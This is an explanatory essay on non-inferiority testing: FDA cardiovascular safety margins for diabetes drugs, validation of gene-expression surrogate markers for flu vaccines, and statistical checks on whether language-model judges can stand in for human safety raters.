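This is a non-inferiority test on the true outcome. The null hypothesis is that the drug raises heart risk by at least 80% (a risk ratio of 1.8), or at the later stage by at least 30% (a ratio of 1.3). The company has to reject it at the 2.5% level. The guidance gives no reason for these limits, so they are conventions, like the 80–125% rule for generics.

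The FDA added that an upper bound below 1.8 would not be enough if the estimate were 1.5. A trial would need more than 460 heart events to get an upper bound below 1.8 with that estimate, and the lower bound would then be above 1.25. The drug would pass the non-inferiority test even though the same data showed it was harmful.

Most diabetes trials had lasted three to six months, and the guidance suggested a minimum of about two years. It also called for trials to include older and sicker patients, and for an independent committee to judge each suspected heart event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

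### How many heart events a trial needs

The precision of the risk ratio depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of patients. If d events are split about equally between two groups of the same size, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/(d/2) + 1/(d/2)) = 2/√d

To pass with a margin M, the logarithm of the observed ratio must be at least 1.96 standard errors below ln M. If the drug has no effect on the heart, the true logarithm is zero, and in 90% of trials the observed one is no more than 1.282 standard errors above it. For 90% power, ln M must leave room for both distances:

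ln M ≥ (1.96 + 1.282) × 2/√d

Solving for d gives

d ≥ 4 × 3.242² / (ln M)² = 42.03 / (ln M)²

For the 1.8 margin, ln M is 0.588 and the trial needs 122 events. For 1.3, ln M is 0.262, less than half as large, and the trial needs 611. The tighter margin takes five times as many events because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of ln M.

Heart events are uncommon, so a trial must be very large to record 611 of them. One trial of high-risk patients had 3.7 events per 100 patients a year. At that rate, the company needs about 16,500 patient-years, which means following more than 8,000 people for two years. In healthier patients with one event per 100 a year, it needs 61,000 patient-years.

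The number also depends on the drug's true effect:

| True risk ratio | Events for the 1.8 margin | Events for the 1.3 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 122 | 611 |
| 1.1 | 174 | about 1,500 |
| 1.2 | 256 | about 6,600 |

A drug that protects the heart needs only half as many events as a neutral one to pass at the 1.3 margin. A drug that raises the risk by 20% is within the margin, but a company could hardly afford a trial large enough to prove it.

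The 1.8 test alone is weak protection. With 122 events, a drug that raises heart risk by 30% passes about 44% of the time. The FDA accepted this for a limited period, provided the company went on to run the stricter test.

### Three trials that passed

The guidance led to large trials of three drugs that lower blood sugar by blocking an enzyme called DPP-4. Each trial compared one drug with a placebo, and both groups also received their usual treatment.

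*Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reports the SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial, which followed patients for a median of 2.1 years. The company's earlier, smaller trials, pooled together, had shown significantly fewer heart events with saxagliptin, but SAVOR found no such benefit.

*Alogliptin after Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (White, Cannon and colleagues, 2013) reports on EXAMINE, a trial in people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. Events therefore accumulated quickly, and the researchers could test both margins in one trial. They planned up to four analyses against the 1.8 margin, starting at about 80 events, and up to two against the 1.3 margin, at 550 and 650 events. Because a single successful analysis was enough to pass, they used stricter cut-offs to keep the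 total risk of falsely certifying the drug at 2.5% for each margin. The upper bound was 1.51 after 83 events and 1.17 after 550.

Green, Bethel and colleagues report TECOS in *Effect of sitagliptin on cardiovascular outcomes in type 2 diabetes*. It was the longest of the three trials, with a median follow-up of 3.0 years, and its main outcome also included hospital admissions for unstable angina.

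| Trial and drug | Patients | Main events, drug / placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Ratio for heart failure admissions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53, saxagliptin | 16,492 | 613 / 609 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | 1.27 (1.07–1.51) |
| EXAMINE, alogliptin | 5,380 | 305 / 316 | 0.96 (upper bound 1.16) | about 1.18 (0.89–1.57) |
| TECOS, sitagliptin | 14,671 | 839 / 851 | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) |

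All three drugs passed easily at 1.3. But in SAVOR, 289 patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was not part of the main outcome. Scirica and colleagues had not expected the increase and cautioned that it could be due to chance because they had tested many outcomes.

The EXAMINE figure for heart failure is a rough calculation from the counts in FDA (2016), 106 patients on alogliptin and 89 on placebo. The increase would not be significant in a difference test, but the interval extends far beyond 1.3, so the trial does not rule out an increase as large as the one in SAVOR. The FDA added heart failure warnings to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin in April 2016. TECOS is reassuring about sitagliptin, with an upper bound of 1.20.

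Including heart failure in a broader outcome would not necessarily have exposed the problem. SAVOR had a secondary outcome that combined the main events with heart failure, unstable angina and procedures to reopen blocked arteries. Saxagliptin patients had 61 more heart failure admissions but 36 fewer of these procedures, and the combined hazard ratio was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11). ACCORD is a clearer example of a combined outcome hiding harm. Its hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths together was 0.90, with an upper bound of 1.04, so the intensive treatment would have passed at the 1.3 limit even though investigators stopped it because of excess deaths.

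For outcomes without a margin, a non-significant difference could still be mistaken for evidence of no difference. In TECOS, 23 patients on sitagliptin and 12 on placebo developed acute pancreatitis, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The TECOS Trial of Sitagliptin vs. Placebo* (2015). Green and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.07) and conclude that the drug did not appear to increase other adverse events. But the counts give a ratio of about 1.9, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.95 to 3.9, which is compatible with anything from no effect to nearly four times the risk.

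### Why careless trials are more likely to pass

Many patients in these trials stopped taking their pills. In SAVOR, 18% of the saxagliptin group and 21% of the placebo group stopped early, and in EXAMINE the figures were 21% and 23%. A patient who has stopped the drug is no longer exposed to any harm it causes, so the two groups become more alike.

Suppose a drug raises heart risk by 30% while people take it, and the risk returns to normal when they stop. If patients take it for only 80% of the trial, the increase over the whole trial is 0.8 × 30% = 24%. With 611 events and a margin of 1.3, the chance that this unacceptable drug passes rises quickly:

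| Share of the trial spent on the drug | Apparent risk ratio | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.30 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1.24 | 8% |
| 50% | 1.15 | 33% |

Poor measurement can have the same effect. Suppose 130 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo have heart attacks, but doctors also record 50 false ones in each group. The ratio falls from 1.30 to 180 / 150 = 1.20. The false events also narrow the confidence interval, so the trial appears more precise than it is. Missed heart attacks are less dangerous in this respect. If doctors miss a third of them in both groups, the ratio stays at 1.30 and the interval widens, so the drug is less likely to pass.

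Axelsson warns that a company hoping to show non-inferiority may therefore gain from sloppy work. The independent committee described in the FDA's guidance protects against false diagnoses, but it can't ensure that patients take their medication.

The result can also depend on which patients the analysis counts. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the drug. This keeps the groups comparable, but it includes the time after patients stopped taking the drug. RxFiles' *SAVOR TIMI 53 Saxagliptin CV Outcomes Trial Summary* therefore recommends a per-protocol analysis for non-inferiority trials, which covers only patients who followed the treatment plan. But if people stop taking the drug because it makes them ill, this analysis may leave out the patients the drug harmed.

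It is safest to run both an intention-to-treat analysis and one restricted to patients taking the drug as planned, and to require both to pass. SAVOR's main analysis was by intention to treat. A second analysis counted events only up to 30 days after the last dose and gave a hazard ratio of 1.03 (0.91 to 1.17). TECOS's main analysis was per-protocol, and its intention-to-treat analysis gave almost the same result. Patients stopping their pills therefore probably did not hide a 30% increase in risk in either trial.

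Two other features of the trials made the groups' results more similar. Doctors could prescribe additional diabetes drugs, and in SAVOR they did so more often for placebo patients (29% against 24%). By the end, average HbA1c was 7.7% in one group and 7.9% in the other. The trial therefore partly compared saxagliptin with other diabetes drugs, and any heart risk they shared would have cancelled out. The trials were also short for drugs that people take for decades. Scirica and colleagues accept that longer treatment might reveal a risk or a benefit.

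A low event rate can also help a drug pass if the margin is an absolute difference. Suppose researchers expect events in 10% of patients and allow 2 percentage points more, a 20% increase in risk. If only 4% of patients have events, the same 2 points allow a 50% increase. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* reports that recalculating margins from the actual event rates changed the outcome of one in four cardiovascular trials. The FDA's limits avoid this problem because they are ratios, so having fewer events widens the confidence interval and makes it harder to pass.

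### Who should have to prove it

Before 2008, anyone who suspected a diabetes drug of causing heart attacks had to prove it. The 2008 guidance instead required the company to show that any increase in risk was acceptably small. Robinson and Froese shifted the burden of proof in the same way for forest models, but the reasons for doing so are stronger for diabetes drugs.

A drug company controls the evidence because it decides how many patients to study, for how long and which outcomes to record. Nissen and Wolski had to work from publicly available summaries, and 27 of the 42 trials had not appeared in a journal. They had no data on individual patients, while the manufacturer had all of it. The company also profits from approval, so it has little reason to collect more evidence if inconclusive results count in the drug's favour.

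Doctors are also unlikely to notice the harm themselves. They might suspect a new drug if a patient taking it developed a rare liver disease, but heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, and no single doctor would detect a 30% increase.

Wrongly certifying a drug as safe can harm many people. About 386,000 Americans filled a prescription for saxagliptin in 2015. If a drug with that many users raised heart risk by 30%, and its users had the same underlying risk as the patients in the SAVOR trial, it would cause about 4,300 extra heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths a year. Most users are probably healthier than those patients, but even at a third of their risk, the drug would cause more than 1,400.

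People also die when a good drug is delayed. On the same assumption about risk, if a drug with as many users reduced heart events by 10%, each year of delay would lead to about 1,400 events that the drug could have prevented. But the delay ends with the trial, while a drug wrongly certified as safe keeps that certification until someone finds the error. Rosiglitazone had been on sale for eight years before Nissen and Wolski warned about its heart risk.

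The harm from delay also depends on what else patients can take. The FDA applied its guidance only to type 2 diabetes, for which doctors had many other treatments. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin immediately to stay alive, and the FDA accepted that a long study of heart risk might not be practical for them.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. After the 2007 alarm, researchers published early results from RECORD, a large trial of rosiglitazone. In *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes*, Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007) found more heart failure but had too little data to determine whether the drug caused heart attacks. The diabetes specialist David Nathan wrote that the analysis "fails to provide exculpatory evidence", as quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Interim analysis: RECORD trial provides inconclusive data regarding cardiovascular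 safety*. Nathan wanted evidence that cleared the drug, but someone who put the burden of proof on its critics could have read the same result as a reason not to act against it.

The critics may have been wrong about heart attacks. AJMC's *Sitagliptin does not cause adverse cardiovascular effects, TECOS trial finds* reports that a later trial refuted the 2007 claims and that the FDA lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone. This weakens the case against the drug, but it does less to weaken the case for the rule, because an adequate trial at the start would have given patients the answer sooner and the company might have kept its sales.

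Under the two margins, a company with an upper bound between 1.3 and 1.8 can sell its drug but must keep collecting evidence. Patients get the drug sooner but bear some of the risk while the second trial runs.

### The argument from cost

In October 2018, after a decade of these trials, the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the two limits were still useful. The panel "split down the middle" on the critical question, according to Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts*. Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that some members would have let companies skip the dedicated heart trials if they ran longer and broader studies before approval.

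In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It did so mainly because none of the completed trials had found an increase in ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood vessels), and some had found a reduction. If nearly every drug passes, regulators learn little from requiring an expensive trial with thousands of patients.

The draft sets minimums for patient exposure to the drug instead of a limit on risk. It asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment in the final stage of trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients should have cardiovascular disease, 600 should be over 65, and 500 should have moderate to severe kidney disease. Independent experts would still judge heart events, and if early data raised concern, the FDA could ask for trials that record enough events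 to rule out a particular level of risk.

These numbers provide much weaker assurance than the old rule. If one in 100 patients has a heart event each year and the control group is the same size, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would produce about 80 events across both groups. A drug with no effect on the heart would then have a 75% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8, but only a 22% chance of ruling out 1.3. Enrolling sicker patients would improve these odds, but the draft does not require the company to rule out either ratio.

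A run of clean trials is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even 20 in a row would be compatible with as many as 14% of new drugs being harmful. The rule may also have improved the record by discouraging companies from developing risky drugs. The FDA's summary covers only ischaemic events, so it leaves out the heart failure in SAVOR, although the committee had stressed that heart safety data should not be limited to diseases of the arteries.

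The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft, and it still approves diabetes drugs based on their effect on blood sugar. In September 2026, it approved efsitora, a weekly insulin, after four trials in which it was non-inferior to daily insulin with a margin of 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c (Campbell, 2026, *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes*).

Companies still run large heart trials when they hope to advertise a benefit, but a company that suspects its drug of harming the heart has no such incentive. Smith (2026), in *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*, describes a trial of 13,299 people that compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide, a drug already known to protect the heart. The non-inferiority margin in such a comparison has to be small enough to preserve part of the known benefit. Tirzepatide was non-inferior,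 with a hazard ratio of 0.92, and in August 2026 the FDA allowed its maker to market it for reducing heart risk.

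## Vaccine trials: testing whether an early marker shows the same effect as the later outcome

In the ACCORD trial, intensive treatment lowered blood sugar, but more patients died. An early marker can mislead vaccine developers in a similar way. Protection from flu takes a whole season to observe, and even the antibody response takes weeks to develop, but the activity of some genes in the blood changes within a day of injection. If that change predicted how well a vaccine works, a company could compare many candidates and quickly drop the weak ones.

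When researchers judge a treatment by a proxy, they call the proxy a surrogate marker. To validate one, they compare the treatment's effect on the marker with its effect on the outcome. Checking an oximeter is simpler, because each reading can be compared with a true value.

### Why prediction is not enough

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a surrogate. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a marker is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Prentice turned this into conditions that an analyst can check. The marker must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that treated and untreated people with the same marker level fare equally well.

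A marker can predict the outcome without capturing the treatment's effect. In this invented trial, a vaccine raises antibodies, and people with high antibodies fall ill less often:

| | Placebo: people | Placebo: ill | Vaccine: people | Vaccine: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High antibodies | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Low antibodies | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 220 (22%) |

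The vaccine still does harm, because it adds 10 percentage points to everyone's risk in a way that doesn't involve the antibodies. Someone who knew only the placebo group's results and the vaccine's effect on antibodies would have expected illness to fall to 12%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes treatments that improved a marker but worsened the outcome it was meant to predict. Some drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but increased sudden deaths, and fluoride treatment made bones denser but increased fractures.

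*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three possible causes, taken from Tyler VanderWeele. The treatment may do harm by another route, as in the table. Something else, such as general good health, may both raise the marker and improve the outcome, so that raising the marker does not itself improve the outcome. Or the treatment may raise the marker in people whom the marker does not protect. For example, a vaccine might raise antibodies only in young people when antibodies protect only old people.

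A difference test is a poor way to check Prentice's whole-effect condition. In a small trial, the test would rarely find a significant effect of treatment among people with the same marker level, so almost any marker that predicts the outcome would pass.

### Putting both effects on one scale

Layla Parast and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024, designed for small trials. They measure the treatment's effect on the outcome as the probability that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, with ties counting as half:

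U_Y = P(Y₁ > Y₀) + ½ P(Y₁ = Y₀)

Here Y₁ is the treated person's outcome and Y₀ the untreated person's. A U_Y of 0.5 means no effect, and 1 means every treated person does better than every untreated one. The analyst calculates U_S for the marker in the same way and takes the difference, δ = U_Y − U_S. Because only the order of the readings matters, the analyst can compare antibody levels directly with gene activity. But two markers can both score 1 even if the treatment changes one much more than the other.

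The original method used a non-inferiority test, which accepted a marker if δ was significantly below a margin ε. Hughes, Parast and colleagues (2025) show in *RISE* that this test can favor a marker that overstates the treatment's effect. Suppose the effect is 0.7 on the outcome, 0.7 on one marker and 0.8 on another, so δ is 0 for the first marker and −0.1 for the second. If both estimates are equally precise, the second marker gets the lower p-value, although the first matches the outcome exactly. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced the one-sided test with TOST, which requires δ to lie between −ε and +ε.

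The invented vaccine has an effect of 0.80 on antibodies and 0.48 on health, so δ is −0.32. With 1,000 people in each group, the one-sided test would certify antibodies as a stand-in for health at any margin, even though the vaccine makes people ill. TOST would not certify them at any margin below 0.32.

The method rules out the paradox by assuming that people with higher marker levels tend to do better, that the treatment raises marker levels if it changes them at all, and that treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same marker level. The invented vaccine violates the last assumption. TOST does not test any of these assumptions, and a later trial that measured only the marker could not reveal a violation.

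### Screening thousands of markers

RISE applies this test to thousands of candidate markers in two steps. The analyst first tests every candidate on one part of the data, correcting for the number of tests. The analyst then combines the markers that passed into a weighted score and tests that score on the rest of the data. Without the split, markers that passed by luck would look good again in the second step.

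Hughes and colleagues tested the screening step on simulated trials with 500 candidate markers each. With more than 30 people, the rate of false certification stayed close to the intended 5%. When the markers were correlated with one another, the average rate fell, but a few simulated trials had very high rates. Power approached 100% for the strongest markers. They also simulated the second step, where a score built from 20 markers always passed if no more than a fifth of them were useless and never passed if at least three-fifths were.

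These results are less reassuring than they look, because Hughes and colleagues set the margin so wide that only a marker with no response to treatment (a value of 0.5) counted as invalid. They acknowledge that a margin this wide would have little practical use. The simulations show that RISE rarely accepts a useless marker, but not how often it accepts a mediocre one.

### The flu vaccine analysis

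Hughes and colleagues then applied RISE to 103 women who had received a seasonal flu vaccine. The outcome was the level of neutralising antibodies after 28 days, averaged over three flu strains, and the candidate markers were the activity levels of 10,086 genes after one day. The study had no placebo group, so they compared each woman's readings before and after vaccination. In this paired version, U is the share of women whose reading rose.

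| | Screening | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 75% | 25% |
| Effect on antibodies (U_Y) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Margin | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Result | 222 genes passed | δ = −0.038, p = 0.003 |

The 90% interval for δ in the evaluation ran from −0.10 to 0.025. The paper labels it a 95% interval, but its width and the p-value fit 90%. Many of the 222 genes are part of the body's early defence against viruses, which makes the result biologically plausible.

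The evaluation used data from very few people. A quarter of 103 is about 26, and one in 26 is 0.038, so the figures are consistent with the gene score rising in all 26 women and antibodies rising in 25.

The test therefore compared two reactions that nearly everyone had. A soreness score from the day after the injection might also have passed if nearly everyone's arm became sore. The study lacked assay sensitivity because it included only a vaccine that worked in almost every participant. To expose a bad marker, researchers would need to see whether it still rises after a vaccine that fails to raise antibodies.

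Hughes and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.77 between the score and antibodies. If it pools readings from before and after vaccination, it is weak evidence that the two measures agree. When a vaccine raises every later reading above every earlier one on both measures, the pooled correlation is about 0.75 even if the measures are otherwise unrelated.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several trials at once. The team analysed 334 people from four flu vaccine studies and grouped the genes into 258 sets with related functions. Seven sets passed the screening at a margin of 0.205, and their combined score passed on reserved data at a margin of 0.148 (p = 0.004). The difference between the two effects hardly varied from study to study. But all four studies tested the same type of vaccine, and 208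 of the 334 people came from the study that had supplied the 103 women.

Antibodies are themselves a proxy for protection, so the 2025 paper calls the genes "surrogates of a surrogate". *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) compared antibodies with actual protection in trials of covid vaccines. Vaccines that raised antibodies more also protected better, but this pattern did not hold once the analysis included the trials of Sanofi's vaccine, which were clear outliers. Adjusting the antibody measure for the virus strains in circulation improved the match. There were too few independent trials to reach a firm conclusion.

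### A perfect marker that fails

The method can also reject good markers. *A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation* (Carlotti and Parast, 2026) gives an example in which the treatment raises both the outcome and the marker by 5 units in everyone. Half the people, say the smokers, start with a marker level 10 units lower than the rest, but everyone starts with about the same outcome.

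Almost every treated person then has a better outcome than almost every untreated one, so U_Y is close to 1. But in a quarter of random pairs, the treated person is a smoker and the untreated person is not, and the smoker's marker is about 5 units lower even after treatment. U_S is therefore about 0.75 and δ about 0.25, although the marker reflects the treatment's effect perfectly. This marker passed the rank-based test in only 7.5% of 500 simulated trials of 50 people.

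Carlotti and Parast instead propose comparing each person's result under treatment with the same person's result without it. Nobody can observe both, so they estimate the missing result with a statistical model. Their method certified the marker in every simulated trial where the data followed the bell curve that the model assumes. When the data did not follow that curve, it certified a valid marker in only 6% of trials, compared with 56% for the rank-based test. Even unlimited data would not remove the influence of the model's starting assumptions. The flu analysis largely avoids this problem because it compares each woman with herself.

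### Margins that preserve part of a known effect

Each of these tests needs a margin. Drug regulators often derive one from the known effect of an existing treatment, using the method in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The analyst estimates the existing treatment's whole effect from earlier placebo-controlled trials and, to be cautious, uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, called M1. The margin, M2, is the largest loss of that effect that is clinically acceptable. Konstan, Ramsey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* that a new treatment typically has to keep at least half of the effect, and more if the existing treatment works very well.

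For example, people with cystic fibrosis often take enzymes from pigs to digest fat. Suppose earlier trials showed that these enzymes raise fat absorption by 35 percentage points, with an interval from 30 to 40. M1 would be 30 points, and requiring a new drug to keep half of that effect would set M2 at 15 points. A real trial of liprotamase, an enzyme made without pigs, used a margin of 15 points in 129 patients. The interval for the difference extended to 16 points worse, so liprotamase narrowly failed the test.

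M1 can be estimated from earlier trials, but only if their patients and methods resemble those of the new trial. M2 requires a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 vaguely and subjectively, and that the final version offered no new definition. Still, the rule ensures that a treatment with no effect can't pass by using up the whole margin.

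### A margin that loosens as the study grows

RISE lets researchers fix a margin in advance, but both flu analyses calculated it from the study's own data. The analyst chooses a desired power, such as 80%, and finds the weakest effect on a marker that a study of the same size would detect that often. For n₁ treated and n₀ untreated people, this is

u* = 0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842) × √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

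The margin is the estimated effect on the outcome minus u*, or zero if that is negative. With 50 people per arm, the square root is 0.058 and u* is 0.644. If the effect on the outcome is 0.7, the margin is 0.056. Other cases follow in the same way:

| People per arm | Effect on outcome | Margin | Weakest marker allowed | Share of the effect it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0 | none | none |
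| 50 | 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.644 | 28% |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.155 | 0.545 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.186 | 0.514 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.341 | 0.644 | 70% |

The margin nearly triples between 50 and 500 people per arm, even though the treatment and the marker stay the same. In a very large study, it approaches 0.2, the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, so a marker that barely responds to treatment would be acceptable. The margin was also larger with more data in the flu study, at 0.29 in the larger part of the data and 0.14 in the smaller part.

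Because u* measures power, a weaker marker is acceptable in a larger study, which can detect weaker effects. But whether a marker with an effect of 0.545 is close enough to an outcome with an effect of 0.7 does not depend on the number of participants.

The algebra makes this plain. To show that the marker is not too weak, the analyst needs

U_Y − U_S + 1.645 × SE < U_Y − u*

where U_Y and U_S are now the estimates and SE is the standard error of their difference. U_Y appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

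U_S > u* + 1.645 × SE

This half of TOST therefore tests only whether the treatment moves the marker enough, and no longer compares the marker's effect with the outcome's. The other half, which rejects markers that respond too strongly, still compares the two effects. But no marker could have failed it in the flu evaluation, because the score's effect would have had to exceed about 1.04, and the maximum is 1.

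Calculating the margin from the same data can also raise the rate of false certification. In *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin*, Sandie, Molinari and colleagues (2022) studied an HIV trial whose margin was 25% of the average improvement in its own control group. They point out that such a margin is an estimate, so the test has to allow for its uncertainty. In this trial, though, ignoring that uncertainty would make the standard error too large and the test too strict.

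RISE can also err in the other direction, by passing markers too often. Once U_Y has cancelled, only U_S varies by chance, but the test still uses the standard error of the difference. With 500 people per arm, an effect of 0.7 on the outcome and a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates, that standard error is about 0.011, while the standard error of U_S is about 0.018. A marker exactly at the limit of 0.545 would therefore pass about 16% of the time instead of 5%. This could not show up in the simulations because their useless markers were unrelated to the outcome.

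A power-based margin is useful for planning a trial with a marker that researchers already trust. They can use u* to check whether a trial of a given size could detect the treatment's effect on the marker. But detecting that effect is useful only if it signals a real benefit, and validation is supposed to establish whether it does. The threshold that Carlotti and Parast propose for their alternative method also depends on power, so it has the same weakness.

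The M1 and M2 rule would set a firmer limit. If a marker had to capture at least half of a cautious estimate of the outcome's effect, the margin for an effect of 0.7 would be about 0.05 with 50 people per arm and 0.08 with 500. This margin would also grow with more data, because M1 becomes more certain, but it could never exceed 0.1, half of the true effect.

Hughes and colleagues call their margin ad hoc and hard to interpret, and recommend repeating the analysis with other margins. When they used stricter margins for screening, fewer genes passed, but the combined score performed about as well. The margin also depends on the chosen power. With 50 people per arm and an effect of 0.7, it is 0.074 at 70% power and 0.030 at 90% power. Parast and Hughes (2026) give 70% as the default for a single marker in *Rank-Based Test to Evaluate a Surrogate Marker*, the manual for their software.

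The 2026 paper suggests two alternatives: deciding how much bias is tolerable, given the benefits and drawbacks of replacing the outcome, or reporting the smallest margin at which the marker would pass. That margin is about 0.10 for the gene score in the 2025 evaluation. When combining several studies, users of the software now supply their own margin unless they choose the power-based one.

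## AI annotators: testing whether a language model can stand in for a human rater

In the flu vaccine studies, the gene markers stood in for a laboratory measurement. AI developers often need a stand-in for human judgement, for example on whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. They commonly use a language model, known as a judge, to label the answers. The judge's labels are the proxy, and the ground truth is the labels from a group of human raters, who often disagree with one another.

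### Eighty texts and no margin

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, validated their language-model judges in a common way. They tested whether a safe answer from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, means that the reasoning was safe too. Two judges scored the reasoning and the answers of 15 such models on about 41,000 prompts per model. They rated every text from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) on twenty principles, such as physical harm and privacy, and a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe.

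Three people then scored 80 of the texts using the same rubric:

| | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: identical scores | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Reasoning: kappa for "unsafe" | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Answers: identical scores | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| Answers: kappa for "unsafe" | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that their judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgements.

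Their check rightly compares the judges with the level people achieve, since 100% is unreachable. The 80 texts were also chosen to include severe violations, which gives the check some assay sensitivity. A judge that called every text safe would have had a kappa of zero.

But Li and colleagues set no margin and report no confidence intervals. They count 80 texts scored on twenty principles as 1,600 scoring samples, although the twenty scores for one text are not independent. If those scores are correlated at just 0.2, the twenty together give about as much information as four independent scores. If half the texts were reasoning, the rate at which a judge and a person gave identical scores would then have a 90% interval of about ±4.5 percentage points. The judges' advantage over people was smaller than that, at 3.8 points for reasoning and 2.4 for answers.

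With only three people, the human benchmark is also sensitive to a single careless rater, who would affect two of the three human-human pairs but only two of the six judge-human pairs. The human average would therefore fall twice as far, making the judges look better by comparison.

The check is weakest for one of the study's main findings, that reasoning was on average more harmful than answers for all 15 models. The largest gap was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. If the judges were slightly harsher than people on reasoning but not on answers, this could produce such a gap in every model. Suppose the difference between a judge's average score and a person's varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 40 reasoning texts and 40 answers, the 90% interval for the judges' extra harshness on reasoning would be about ±0.07 points, more than twice the largest gap.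 The finding that some models reason unsafely and then give a safe answer depends less on such small differences.

### Measuring agreement among people who disagree

A language model's accuracy against the majority label is hard to interpret when human raters disagree. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that individual raters also differ from the majority, so a person would not score 100% either. To tell whether a model's 85% is good, we need to know how well a person would score.

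Researchers therefore measure how consistently raters agree with one another, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement, D_o, is the share of pairs of labels for the same item that differ. The disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is the share that would differ if all the labels were shuffled among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means raters disagree systematically. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales, where a larger difference can count as a larger disagreement.

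In this invented example, three raters each label 100 chatbot transcripts as harmful or harmless:

| Raters who flag the transcript | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transcripts | 71 | 14 | 4 | 11 |

The raters are split on 18 transcripts, and on each of those, two of the three pairs of labels differ. D_o is therefore 18 × (2/3) / 100 = 0.12. Of the 300 labels, 55 are "harmful", or 18.3%, so the probability that two randomly chosen labels differ is about 2 × 0.183 × 0.817 = 0.30. Alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.60, although the pairs agree 88% of the time. A judge that never flags anything would agree with the average rater 82% of the time.

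### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with one person at a time, using everyone else as the reference:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, calculate how well the model's label matches the remaining raters' labels. For categories, this is the share of those raters who chose the same label. Do the same for the rater set aside.
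3. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to determine whether the model's share is more than the rater's share minus a margin, ε. If so, the model wins against that rater.
5. Repeat for every rater, with stricter cut-offs to allow for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

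This is a set of non-inferiority tests. A model is cheaper than a person, so researchers may accept one that is slightly worse, and ε is the allowance they make for the lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.10 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.20 for experts.

Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than a rater on 8, the rater does better on 12, and they tie on 80. The model does at least as well as the rater on a 0.88 share of the items, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 0.92. The model is therefore behind by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.045. At ε = 0.20, the margin for replacing an expert, the model is 3.6 standard errors inside the margin and wins. At ε = 0.10, the margin for replacing a crowd worker, it is only 1.3 standard errors inside and doesn't win.

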